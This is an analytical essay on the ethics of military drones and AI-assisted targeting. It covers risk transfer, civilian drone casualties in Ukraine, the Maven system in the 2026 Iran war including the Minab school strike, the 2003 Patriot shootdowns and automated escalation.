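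A common reply is that archers, artillery and bombers also put more distance between a fighter and his enemy. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014) quotes Strawser's view that drones merely continue this history. On this view, people who accept the older weapons have no reason to reject drones on this ground. The comparison with artillery is weak because guns draw return fire. High-altitude bombing is closer. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 without losing anyone to enemy fire. But Kahn had campaigns like that one in mind, so the comparison shows only that his objection, if correct, applies to much more than drones. Small Wars Journal's *RPA Ethics* dismisses many complaints about drones as complaints about air war in general, but still treats unequal risk as a problem specific to remotely piloted aircraft.

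A better reply to Kahn is that the right to kill can rest on defending others as well as oneself. A police sniper who shoots a hostage-taker may be in no danger, but the shot can still be justified because the hostage is. Similarly, a drone pilot in a distant city may be defending the infantry in a trench or the town behind it. The justification depends on whether the target threatens somebody. Kahn's objection still applies, but only when a side with nobody within the enemy's reach attacks soldiers who are retreating or have no means of harming anyone.

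Strawser answers that soldiers with a just cause do not owe their opponents a fair fight. This argument works if one side is in the right and the soldiers on the other side can be held responsible for fighting. Kahn would reply that a frightened conscript does not deserve to die just because his government is wrong.

The war in Ukraine is dangerous for both armies. Both have drones, and Russia's Rubikon units hunt Ukrainian drone pilots. Kahn's paradox applies more to a rich army that sends machines against an enemy that cannot reach their operators. Some writers fear that governments would also start such wars more readily, a separate claim discussed in a later section.

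### Risk transfer

Civilians might have a complaint even if enemy soldiers do not. The sociologist Martin Shaw uses the term "risk-transfer war" for the way Western armies reduced their own losses after Vietnam. In *Risk-Transfer Militarism and the Legitimacy of War After Iraq*, he traces the pattern through the Gulf War of 1991, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. Governments feared losing public support if their soldiers died, so they relied on air power and on local allies who did much of the fighting on the ground. When bombs hit the wrong place, civilians died instead of Western soldiers.

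Shaw calls this way of fighting a "militarism of small massacres". A single mistaken strike might kill a wedding party or a busload of refugees, too few people to turn voters against the war, but the deaths add up over many strikes. Shaw accepts that this method comes closer to the standards of a just war than the methods of earlier wars, in which armies deliberately attacked civilians on a huge scale. Shaw (2009) describes the Kosovo war as a pioneering example of the newer method.

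Risk is transferred to civilians only if they are worse off than they would have been had the soldiers taken more risk. A robot that protects soldiers while civilians face the same danger as before makes the risks more unequal but does not transfer any. Anyone who alleges risk transfer therefore has to compare what happened with another way of fighting the same battle.

Shaw's example of the Gulf War shows how hard it can be to identify risk transfer. In *The Legitimacy of War Today*, published by E-International Relations, he writes that the fighting may have killed as few as 3,000 civilians directly, while perhaps 100,000 or more people died indirectly. Some died of disease after American bombing destroyed infrastructure, and others died when the Iraqi government crushed the revolts that followed the war. The deaths from disease are a plausible case of risk transfer if a ground campaign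 could have spared the power stations and waterworks. The deaths in the revolts are harder to classify because Iraqi forces killed those people, and the coalition could have protected them only by fighting on, which might have killed a great many others.

### Whose safety comes first

Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin defend something close to risk transfer as a matter of principle. Kasher is a philosopher who wrote the Israeli military's first ethical code, and Yadlin was a general who commanded its college for senior officers. According to *"The Most Moral Army in the World"?*, a critical account of the code, they set out their principles for fighting terrorism in two academic articles in 2005.

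Their ranking depends on who controls the territory. Where Israel is in effective control, the army must put the safety of bystanders above that of its soldiers. Elsewhere, limiting the danger to soldiers comes before limiting the danger to civilians who live near the terrorists. Kasher and Yadlin give two main reasons. A soldier is "a citizen in uniform", as *Ghosts of Gaza* quotes them, and a state needs a good reason to endanger a citizen. And the terrorists are responsible for the mixing of fighters and civilians, because they chose to fight from among civilians. Kasher and Yadlin also require the army to keep the harm to bystanders in proportion to what it gains.

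The philosophers Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer answered in *Israel: Civilians & Combatants* (2009), after the war in Gaza that winter. They call the ranking "wrong and dangerous" because it erodes the distinction between combatants and noncombatants, on which the rules of war depend. Soldiers are armed and trained, and their attack endangers bystanders. Margalit and Walzer argue that it isn't enough for soldiers not to mean to kill civilians, and that they must show it by accepting some risk themselves.

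To test the ranking, Margalit and Walzer imagine that Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, has seized Manara, a kibbutz in northern Israel. In one version its fighters hold Israeli citizens there. In others the people around the fighters are foreign volunteers, foreign protesters, or villagers brought over from southern Lebanon. Margalit and Walzer think the army should accept the same limit on civilian deaths in every version as it would set for Israelis. *Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality*, a law journal article, criticises what it calls their "as-if" thesis, that a commander should judge the expected harm as if the civilians were citizens of his own state.

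Kasher and Yadlin replied that soldiers' duty to take risks for civilians depends on whether their army has effective control of the territory. Margalit and Walzer found this "radically misleading". In the June 2009 exchange, they pointed out that an army does not control territory it is attacking, or it would have no need to attack. In the story, Hezbollah controls Manara, though the kibbutz is legally part of Israel. If Israeli soldiers must take risks for the civilians there, then lack of control cannot excuse them from taking risks for civilians in Gaza.

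Margalit and Walzer's demand covers only the people whom a state's army puts in danger, a narrower scope than some readers thought. In their reply to the political scientist Shlomo Avineri that August, they say that a state owes its own citizens health care, schooling and police protection that it does not owe to foreigners.

One objection, made in a letter to The New York Review of Books, is that most Israeli soldiers are conscripts. A professional soldier has accepted the possibility of death as part of the job, but a conscript is a civilian whom the state has compelled to serve. Much of Ukraine's infantry is also conscripted. This is a good reason for governments to spend more on protecting conscripts, but it is less clear that it justifies shifting the danger to nearby civilians, who had even less choice.

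The as-if thesis also has a weakness. Hostages may accept a high risk in an operation that could free them, but villagers who have nothing to gain from the attack have no such reason to accept it. A limit set with hostages in mind could therefore expose the villagers to too much risk.

Neither side gives a formula for how much risk a soldier must take. Walzer (2016) reads Kasher and Yadlin as requiring soldiers to accept "zero" risk beyond what the military situation produces, at least for Israeli soldiers in the conditions the two describe in Gaza. Kasher and Yadlin (2016) agree that the central difficulty is that terrorists operate from within a population that isn't directly involved. International law requires attackers to take feasible precautions to spare civilians, but doesn't specify how much danger to soldiers makes a precaution infeasible.

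### Clearing a building

One case in this dispute concerns terrorists in a building with civilians inside. Suppose there are several terrorists and ten civilians, and an army has decided it must clear the building. It can bomb the building, send in soldiers, or send in a remotely operated robot. The invented numbers below are the expected casualties, dead or injured, for each choice.

| Invented case | Soldiers | Civilians |
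|---|---|---|
| Bomb | 0 | 6 |
| Soldiers | 2 | 1 |
| Robot that always succeeds | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Robot that fails half the time, then soldiers | 1.1 | 1 |
| Robot that fails half the time, then a bomb | 0.1 | 3.5 |

If the army can only bomb the building or send in soldiers, the two sides disagree. Outside territory that Israel controls, Kasher and Yadlin would not require soldiers to enter for the civilians' sake, though they might rule out the bomb because six casualties would be disproportionate. Margalit and Walzer would ask whether the army would bomb the building if ten of its own citizens were inside. It presumably would not, so in their view the army must send in the soldiers or find another way.

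A reliable robot removes most of the disagreement because it puts both soldiers and civilians in less danger than sending soldiers would. The 0.1 in the table is the risk to the robot's operators, and probably no one would choose the bomb to spare them that. The robot also meets Strawser's condition, since it clears the building and harms fewer bystanders.

The lower figure for civilians is plausible but not guaranteed. A soldier who enters a dark room may have a fraction of a second to decide whether the person in the corner is armed. The operator of a remotely controlled robot can wait, because the worst that can happen is the loss of a machine. Pfaff's case for autonomous weapons, as Communications of the ACM reports it, includes the claim that they tend to be more precise than human combatants, but a robot does not need to be autonomous to be able to wait. An operator who looks through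 a camera may also miss a child behind a sofa. The result also depends on what the robot carries. The robots that attacked the school in Kupiansk brought the building down, which would have endangered anyone inside about as much as a bomb.

When a robot fails, the old disagreement returns. In the last two rows, the robot succeeds half the time and causes 0.5 civilian casualties whether or not it succeeds. If soldiers follow when it fails, their expected casualties are 0.1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.1, and the civilians' are 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. Even this poor robot nearly halves the soldiers' casualties without increasing the civilians'. If a bomb follows instead, the soldiers' figure stays at 0.1, but the civilians' rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 6 = 3.5. Compared with sending soldiers in from the start, this transfers risk, because the army avoids 1.9 casualties among its soldiers and adds 2.5 among civilians.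 Compared with bombing at once, it is an improvement. An army could truthfully describe the same operation either way, depending on what it says it would otherwise have done.

The table also applies only if the army has to clear the building. If sending soldiers would have been too dangerous, a commander might have gone around it and harmed nobody inside. With cheap robots, he may decide to clear ten such buildings, and even if every robot succeeds, the expected civilian casualties come to 5.

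In *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) argue that the main moral question about "killer robots" is whether they redistribute risk fairly. They consider this more important than Sparrow's objection about responsibility, and they argue that some of the weapons would meet this standard. A robot that makes both soldiers and civilians safer easily meets it. The difficult case is a robot that saves two soldiers but slightly raises the danger to civilians. In the just war tradition, a large gain for soldiers does not automatically justify a new harm to civilians, so Simpson and Müller do not defend the weapons by adding up lives saved. A commander would need some further reason to use a robot that endangers civilians in this way.

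### Civilians hit by short-range drones in Ukraine

The main public record of civilian casualties comes from the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine. Its latest monthly report, *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict — October 2026* (2026), attributes 68 deaths and 380 injuries that month to short-range drones, including FPV drones. The table adds figures for February, May and June 2026 from the same series, for July from UN text in Global Issues' *Ukraine* (2026), and for September from the summary of that month's report in UA.News' *Russian shelling claimed the lives of 328 people in September* (2026). The shares for February, May and June are calculated from the monthly totals.

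| Month in 2026 | Killed by short-range drones | Injured | Share of all civilian casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 52 | 222 | 29% |
| May | 64 | 539 | 30% |
| June | 89 | 588 | 30% |
| July | 111 | 710 | 27% |
| September | 87 | 475 | 23% |
| October | 68 | 380 | 19% |

In these six months, short-range drones killed 471 civilians and injured 2,914. UN News' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025) gives lower totals for the whole period from February 2022 to April 2025, with 395 killed and 2,635 injured. July was the worst month of the full-scale war for such attacks, according to Meduza's *437 civilians dead, 2,610 hurt* (2026). Casualties fell by 45% between July and October. The monitors report fewer casualties of all kinds in the Kherson region in October and think a temporary local ceasefire may partly explain this.

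These are minimum figures, and the monitors revise them as they verify more cases. Their count of civilians killed by all weapons in May rose from 274 in their first report to 282 a month later. They have little access to Russian-occupied territory or to Russia. Russian authorities claim that attacks with all types of weapons in October killed at least 90 people in occupied territory and 59 in Russia, but the monitors could not verify most of these allegations. The record therefore probably understates the harm that Ukrainian drones do.

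### Deliberate attacks, mistakes and volume

Some of the attacks were deliberate. In *They are hunting us*, the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine (2025) concluded that Russian forces had committed murder as a crime against humanity through months of drone attacks on civilians in Kherson province, and that the primary purpose of the attacks was to spread terror. By October 2025 the commission had traced such attacks across an area more than 300 kilometres long (UN in Ukraine, *Russian authorities committed crimes against humanity targeting civilian population through drone attacks*, 2025). People who have fled front-line towns told monitors they felt hunted when they went shopping or walked their dogs (UN in Ukraine, 2026).

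An FPV pilot can see the target until the moment of impact, which should in principle help him spare civilians. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, treats the pilot's view of the target as evidence of intent, because a pilot who can see a bus and still hits it is unlikely to have mistaken it for a tank. The institute also quotes a Russian drone unit near Kherson that told residents on Telegram that "any vehicle" in the area was a legitimate target. It argues that Russia attacks civilians partly to empty settlements near the front, which its troops can then enter more easily. If so, Russian commanders are making their own soldiers' advance safer by terrorising civilians, which is a much worse wrong than the accidental strikes in most of Shaw's examples.

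The institute collected 117 FPV strikes on civilian targets between August and December 2025, nearly two thirds of them in the Kharkiv and Donetsk regions. It rightly calls them an illustrative sample, since the list contains only one strike in the Kherson region, where the commission had documented a long campaign. The list also relies on statements by Ukrainian officials, so it cannot show how often Ukrainian drones hit civilians.

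Other casualties presumably result from mistakes. Video can be poor, a farmer's van can look like an army van, and a jammed drone may come down on whatever is below it. The monthly UN reports classify casualties by weapon, not by intent, so nobody can calculate from them what proportion were accidental.

Civilian casualties could also rise because armies use more drones, even if pilots become no crueller or more careless. The institute estimates that Russia produced about two million FPV drones in 2025 and Ukraine close to three million. If an army launched two million drones in a year and one in a thousand hit a civilian, there would be 2,000 civilian casualties. Production is probably still growing, since Ukraine's procurement agency contracted for 300% more drones in 2026 than in 2025, according to Mediafax's *Bilanțul Kievului după atacurile cu drone din 2026* (2026).

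The institute does not think volume explains the pattern. It notes that 95% of civilian harm from drones in January 2025 occurred in Ukrainian-held territory, although both armies had plenty of drones. This is suggestive, but the monitors see less on the Russian side, and the two sides may have different numbers of civilians living near the front. The commission's investigations and the pilots' live view of their targets are stronger evidence of intent. The monthly reports do not include the number of drone attacks, which would be needed alongside the number of victims to judge how much volume matters.

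The UN figures do not show that AI caused any of this harm, because the monitors do not record whether a drone had terminal guidance or whether software chose the target. Most FPV drones still have a human pilot. The evidence of deliberate attacks concerns what those pilots chose to do, and human control did not protect the civilians they attacked.

Older ways of attacking from a safe distance are at least as deadly to civilians as drones. Glide bombs, which aircraft release from well behind the front, killed 92 civilians in October, compared with 68 killed by short-range drones. On 2 November, several bombs hit a school in Komyshuvakha where people had gathered to collect aid, and Ukrainian authorities put the death toll at 72, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *In Ukraine Civilians Die at Alarming Rates Amid Intensifying Attacks* (2026). Fewer civilians might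 die if drones replaced such bombs, but so far armies are using both.

AI could still change how many civilians are harmed. Software that gets drones through jamming, or lets one pilot fly several at once, would increase the number of successful attacks, which would harm more civilians unless each attack became more discriminating. A weapon that chose its own targets would take the final decision away from a pilot who might want to hit a bus, but a commander could still send it to a road full of civilian traffic, set to attack any vehicle.

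## The military value and the dangers of speed

Premise 3 of the argument for military AI says that it lets machines act faster and lets fewer people run them. "Faster" can refer to quite different things in war:

- *Reaction time* is how long a force takes to respond to something already coming at it, such as a missile.
- *Strike time* is how long a force takes to get from finding a target to hitting it.
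- *Volume* is the number of targets a force can attack in a day.

A force can improve one of these without improving the others. A car factory may finish a car every minute even though each car takes a day to build. Similarly, a headquarters may approve 1,000 targets a day even though each takes a week to pass through its staff.

A short reaction time protects soldiers, and a short strike time can too. Suppose an enemy howitzer fires 20 shells in five minutes and then drives away. A strike that arrives after twelve minutes hits an empty field, and so does one that arrives after six, so halving the strike time gains nothing. A strike after three minutes hits the gun before it fires its last eight shells, and also prevents it from firing the next day. The value of speed therefore depends on how quickly the enemy moves. A high volume of strikes helps when the enemy has many such guns, because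 any that survive the first day can fire on the second.

According to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, an anonymous source told The Washington Post that faster planning had reduced Iran's ability to strike back in the war that the United States and Israel began against it in February 2026. That is plausible, since a missile launcher destroyed on the ground cannot fire at an American base. But the source gave no figures, and *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Iran was still attacking American forces in the region nine months after the war began.

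### When speed is forced

Suppose a radar detects a missile 30 km away, flying straight at it at 1 km per second. The missile will arrive in 30 seconds, but the crew has less time than that to fire because their interceptor also has to fly. Suppose they want to hit the missile at least 10 km away, and their interceptor also travels at 1 km per second. The interceptor needs 10 seconds to cover that distance, and the missile reaches the 10 km mark 20 seconds after detection, so the crew must fire within 10 seconds. They lose some of those seconds while the radar works out the missile's course. Against a missile twice as fast, they would have to fire at the moment of detection.

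People can hardly deliberate in ten seconds, let alone about several missiles at once. A force under this kind of attack must either automate its response or accept that some missiles will get through. Commanders can still decide beforehand where the system may fire, at what kinds of object, and when to switch it on.

Buildings don't move, so if a commander plans to bomb a headquarters next week, an extra hour of checking usually does no harm, unless, for example, the people inside are about to leave. A commander may also want to hit hundreds of sites at once, before the enemy can disperse its aircraft and launchers. But surprise is a reason to hurry only with the targets that can move or shoot back, and a warehouse can be bombed on the second day.

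### Minutes per target

The time available to check each target depends on the number of reviewers. Twenty reviewers working twelve hours each have 20 × 12 × 60 = 14,400 minutes between them. If they have to check 1,000 targets, they can spend an average of 14.4 minutes on each.

| Targets in one 12-hour day | Minutes for each, with 20 reviewers | Reviewers needed to give each an hour |
|---|---|---|
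| 100 | 144 | 9 |
| 300 | 48 | 25 |
| 500 | 28.8 | 42 |
| 1,000 | 14.4 | 84 |
| 5,000 | 2.9 | 417 |

These are upper limits because they assume that reviewers take no breaks and that only one person looks at each target. If a second person must check every target independently, the 14.4 minutes become 7.2.

Software that finds targets faster can leave too little time to check each one unless the army hires more reviewers or makes each check quicker. Supporters of AI reply that by speeding up tedious preparation, the software gives commanders more time for careful judgement. Stewart and Hinds, a military adviser and a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, think this oversimplifies how armies make decisions. They point out that staff come to understand a situation partly by working through it, so an officer who receives a finished plan may know less about it than one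 who helped write it.

Some checks also take time that computers cannot shorten. Someone has to watch a building for a day or more to learn when children walk past it. Stewart and Hinds cite the American drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul on 29 August 2021, during the evacuation. The responsible commander said afterwards that his forces had not had time to study the pattern of life around the target.

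### What Maven does and how much work it saves

The Maven Smart System is the American military's main decision-support system for finding targets and planning strikes. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main contractor.

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from CSIS, a research institute in Washington, explains how the system works. Image-recognition software searches satellite pictures and drone video and draws a yellow box around anything that may be a target. An operator selects a box and compares the distance, fuel and time to strike for the aircraft or weapons that could reach it. The operator can then order the strike and watch the result in the same program. Staff used to do this work on eight or nine separate systems and moved the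 information between them by hand, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief.

Much of the time saved may therefore come from connecting databases, which does not require AI. Drew Cukor, the marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that his people used to spend about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. At that ratio, an analyst who spent an eight-hour shift on one target did 14.4 minutes of analysis, the same time that the 20 reviewers above can give each of 1,000 targets. So reviewing many more targets need not mean less thought about each one. But Cukor was making a rough remark in an interview, and analysts may also notice while gathering data that two sources disagree. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, but cites no test of this.

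The most quoted evidence of Maven's efficiency comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a Georgetown University study. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco reports that about 20 people using it matched the performance of the American targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff.

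The comparison is weaker than its fame suggests. Probasco was studying how the army and the companies managed to build the software, and she makes the comparison in two sentences, without giving data or defining "performance". Her team interviewed people involved in the project and watched one exercise, in June 2023. The 2003 cell worked in a real war, against an enemy that hid and shot back, while the corps fired at practice targets. It is also unclear whether the 20 people include everyone who maintained the software and its data.

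Joe O'Callaghan, the colonel who led Maven's development at the corps, has since given a more modest figure. He said on a podcast that Maven let staff plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq War with a tenth of the manpower, according to Hvylya's summary of The Economist. He may have meant a broader job than running a targeting cell, so both figures could be right, but both come from inside the project. Maven plausibly saves a great deal of labour, but nobody outside the project has measured how much.

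The corps has become faster as well as smaller. An officer told C4ISRNET, a defence news site, that a "target pass" now takes less than a minute. If he meant handing a target to the unit that fires, the full strike takes longer, because the shell or missile still has to fly. Army leaders also hope for units that can make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to attack and which to drop. In a unit of 20 people, each decision would get 1.2 minutes of one person's time, even if all 20 did nothing else.

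A check that short is enough only if the software is usually right. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 put Maven's accuracy in identifying objects at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts. If accuracy here means the share of labels that were correct, Maven would make about 400 mistakes in 1,000 labels and analysts would make about 160. The data are old, and the software has probably improved a lot since then.

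### The Air Force's planning trials

The US Air Force has published more detail about speed than the Army has, based on a series of trials in 2025 called DASH. Teams from several companies wrote software in about two weeks, and the Air Force compared the software's output with that of military staff.

In the second trial, staff and AI tools had to choose the best available weapon for each target. The AI tools produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while staff produced three in about 16 minutes, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The tools were therefore about 400 times faster per plan. Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that two companies' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour.

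Henley reports that the software was as accurate as the staff, while a general on the project told Breaking Defense that some of the AI plans would not have worked and that their faults were subtle, such as a sensor that did not suit the weather. Both statements can be true if the staff also made many mistakes. But officers may find it harder to spot a subtle fault in a machine's plan than in one they have just written.

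Checking then takes up most of the time. If an officer needs five minutes to check a plan, checking all ten takes 50 minutes, three times as long as the staff needed to write their three. A commander who needs one plan has little use for 300 solutions per problem, so the officer can save time by stopping at the first usable plan. Henley mentions one tool whose recommendations were valid 70% of the time. At that rate, the officer would check 1.4 plans on average, which takes about seven minutes. That would be about twice as fast as the staff's 16 minutes, instead of 400 times as fast.

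In the third trial, people and AI systems had to make more complicated plans, such as how to protect a disabled ship or move aircraft from a damaged base. The Air Force reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley) that AI systems took under a minute and people took about 19 minutes. The best AI tool produced usable plans 97% of the time, compared with 48% for people.

The 48% is surprisingly low for professionals, and Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) gives some reasons. The organisers put participants under pressure and deliberately chose problems outside their normal training. Some participants were junior, including one with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Participants had to remember about 20 pages of new material and work without their usual networks, which are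 classified. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the briefing material so that its software could read it. The comparison also sets the best of several tools, at 97%, against typical human performance. An experienced staff working on familiar problems would probably have done much better than 48%.

Still, staff often face unfamiliar problems in war, and they could realistically fail by forgetting a detail on page 14. The trial is good evidence that software can draft plans quickly from clean data, but weaker evidence of how much faster a headquarters would become. Generating these plans is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's own scheme for producing an order that a unit can carry out. If each step took 19 minutes, the whole process would take 247 minutes, and cutting one step to a minute would shorten it by 7%. The colonel in charge said that none of the tools was ready for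 operational use.

### AI-assisted targeting in the war with Iran

The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, was Maven's largest known test. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said that AI tools had reduced some work from hours or days to seconds, and that people always made the final decision on what to attack, according to RTÉ. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said Maven identified the most important targets and helped to choose the weapons. Cooper's command counted 1,000 targets struck on the first day and more than 13,000 by 9 April, according to Vision of Humanity.

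Other details come from anonymous sources. Maven contained Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic. Sources told The Washington Post that Maven and Claude together had suggested hundreds of targets with exact coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026). The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets. Both accounts may be true if other software found the sites and Claude helped sort them. The Americans also used Claude in the operation that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, but it is unclear what for. Hours before the bombing of Iran began, President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products within six months, after a dispute over surveillance and fully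 autonomous weapons.

Nobody has published how many of the 13,000 targets Maven suggested, how long people spent checking them or how many suggestions they rejected. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance, and Al-Monitor (2026) could only assume that the system had played a central role in the pace of the strikes. CSIS says 1,000 targets in a day is ten times what was possible before Maven, but gives no source for the earlier figure.

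The first day is also a poor measure of volume, because staff had prepared the list over several days and had known about some of the sites for years. From then until 9 April, the Americans struck an average of about 300 targets a day. This fits a CSIS estimate, quoted by Al-Monitor, of 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. By July, Cooper was telling Washington that his forces had mostly run out of targets on their list, according to Axios sources cited by O'Connor.

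Iran had still not given in by late November. Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. Iran's resistance counts against the hope that faster decisions will shorten wars and so save soldiers, although one war is not conclusive and nobody knows how this one would have gone without Maven. American troops in the region remain exposed as long as the fighting continues.

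### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab (Hindustan Times, *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*). They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children (The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). The Pentagon had not released its investigation by 26 November, so the account below relies mainly on officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* gives a full summary.

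The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. Walls and separate entrances had since divided it from the compound, and satellite images showed a playground. An analyst recorded some of these changes as early as 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military. Then negotiations with Iran collapsed, and the Trump administration ordered an overwhelming opening attack. Staff had only days to assess more than 1,000 targets. Intelligence officers, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders reviewed the site, and all of them trusted the record. The command had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and no one from the team looked at the school.

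In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and the sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. Bloomberg later listed over-reliance on AI among several causes, because some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for finding such faults and that there was no evidence against its software. These accounts are mostly compatible. People had failed to correct the record long before the war, and misplaced trust in Maven may help explain why nobody caught the mistake in time.

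The role of haste is harder to judge. Several people checked the site and missed the error, and another hour with the same wrong record would not have helped them. Someone needed to compare recent satellite images with old ones. If that takes an hour per site, 20 specialists could check 1,000 sites in a little over four twelve-hour days, which may have been roughly the time available. Semafor's sources did not know whether anyone had asked for such a comparison. Because the building could not move, the Americans could also have left it off the first day's list until someone had checked the images.

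AI might also have prevented the strike. Palantir has since added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and it has already found some, according to a source quoted in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces seldom ask for such functions and so do not get them. He thinks checking the results of strikes afterwards is more important than settling whether a person or a machine made each decision.

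Attacking more targets can harm more civilians even if the error rate falls. If an army attacks 100 targets and 1% of them are mistakes, it makes one mistake. If better software halves the error rate but the army attacks 1,000 targets, it makes five.

The evidence from earlier wars is thin. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examines American strikes in Somalia, where Project Maven's software arrived in December 2017, and finds no evidence that the software reduced civilian harm. How many strikes used the software is still secret, so any rise in deaths could have other causes, such as looser rules or more frequent strikes. Shabibi also describes the 2019 raid in Syria against the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor says that he and his friends, two of whom died, were farm workers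 on their way home. The American military rejected his claim.

Israel's use of a system called Lavender in Gaza raises another problem, which is whether people really check a machine's suggestions. The section on human judgement covers this, along with the experiments on automation bias.

### The Patriot errors of 2003

Unlike the attackers in Minab, an air-defence crew cannot set its own timetable. The American Patriot system fires missiles at aircraft and incoming missiles. Its software classifies whatever the radar detects by speed, height, flight path and whether the object responds to an electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft. An operator is in the loop in semi-automatic mode, but only on the loop in automatic mode, when the system fires by itself at anything it has classified as a threat.

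During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when the software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The aircraft did not answer the identification signal. The crew believed a missile was coming for them and had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy Hornet over Iraq, killing its pilot, after the software misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. According to the analyst Paul Scharre's reconstruction, that battery was in automatic mode, so when the crew were ordered to make its launchers ready, the system fired without anyone making a further decision.

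Human approval did not save the Tornado, because the Patriot crew knew little beyond what the software showed them. According to Stewart and Hinds, one of the major failings an investigation found was that "operators were trained to trust the system's software". The British board of inquiry found that the software defined anti-radiation missiles very broadly because it had to cover many models from around the world. The board also thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, if the crew had waited. The crew seemed to have no time, but waiting a few more seconds might have saved two lives. The same delay could have killed the Patriot crew if the threat had been real.

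The Patriot's designers had prepared it for heavy missile attacks, but in this war friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. According to the US Defense Science Board, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, all successfully, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Under those conditions, even a very accurate classifier produces many false alarms. If the software had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine correct ones, so nearly a third of its warnings would have been wrong. Crews who had practised mainly against missiles had little reason to expect so many false alarms.

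People make similar mistakes without AI. O'Connor recalls that in 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board, and that investigators blamed errors by the cruiser's overwhelmed crew. Switching a battery to manual control therefore does not make it safe. Better ways of identifying friendly aircraft would reduce the danger in either mode.

### When automated forces react to each other

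A Patriot battery that fires at a friendly aircraft by mistake does not usually start a battle, because the two are on the same side. Two hostile forces with automatic responses could be more dangerous. Suppose a patrol drone drifts towards a border, and the air defence software on the other side switches on a targeting radar. The drone's software treats the radar as a sign of an attack and starts to jam it. The defences treat the jamming as the start of an attack and fire, and the first side's artillery software then locates the launcher and fires at it. An officer could defend each of these rules on its own, but if each response takes two seconds, the exchange goes from a stray drone to shelling in under ten seconds.

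Whether such an exchange grows or dies out depends on both sides' rules. Suppose side A answers every hostile act with 0.9 times as much force, and side B answers with 1.3 times as much. Each full round then multiplies the violence by 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17. At two seconds per response, a round takes four seconds, so there are 15 rounds in a minute. In the minute a supervisor spends working out what is happening, the exchange becomes about 10.5 times as violent (1.17 to the power of 15). If B had answered with equal force, the exchange would have faded. A's restrained rule is therefore not enough to prevent escalation, and A cannot test its software against B's because B keeps its rules secret.

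There seems to be no public record of two automated forces escalating in this way. The best-known analogy is from financial markets, where American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour on 6 May 2010, and automated trading added to the fall. At a panel reported in Computer Weekly's *Military AI caught in tension between speed and control*, Keith Dear, a technology executive at Fujitsu, drew a comparison with stock trading but concluded that people should leave fast military decisions to machines, with an AI watching the AI. He called keeping someone in the loop "a choice to lose". On the same panel, Rupert Jones, a retired British general, described war as a race in which the faster side can gain momentum even with imperfect decisions. If both sides believe this, each has a reason to remove the pauses in which a person could stop the exchange.

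The market analogy understates the danger in some ways and overstates it in others. An exchange can halt trading for everyone and cancel some trades, but no one has the authority to halt two opposing armies, and no one can undo an explosion. On the other hand, computers can trade thousands of times a second, while drones and shells take minutes to arrive and eventually run out. Most weapons also still need a person to fire them.

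During the Iraq war, between the two Patriot shootdowns, an American F-16's instruments indicated that a radar had locked on to it. The pilot fired a missile at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery. No one was hurt. The incident would have been the kind of exchange described above if the battery had been hostile and the aircraft had responded automatically.

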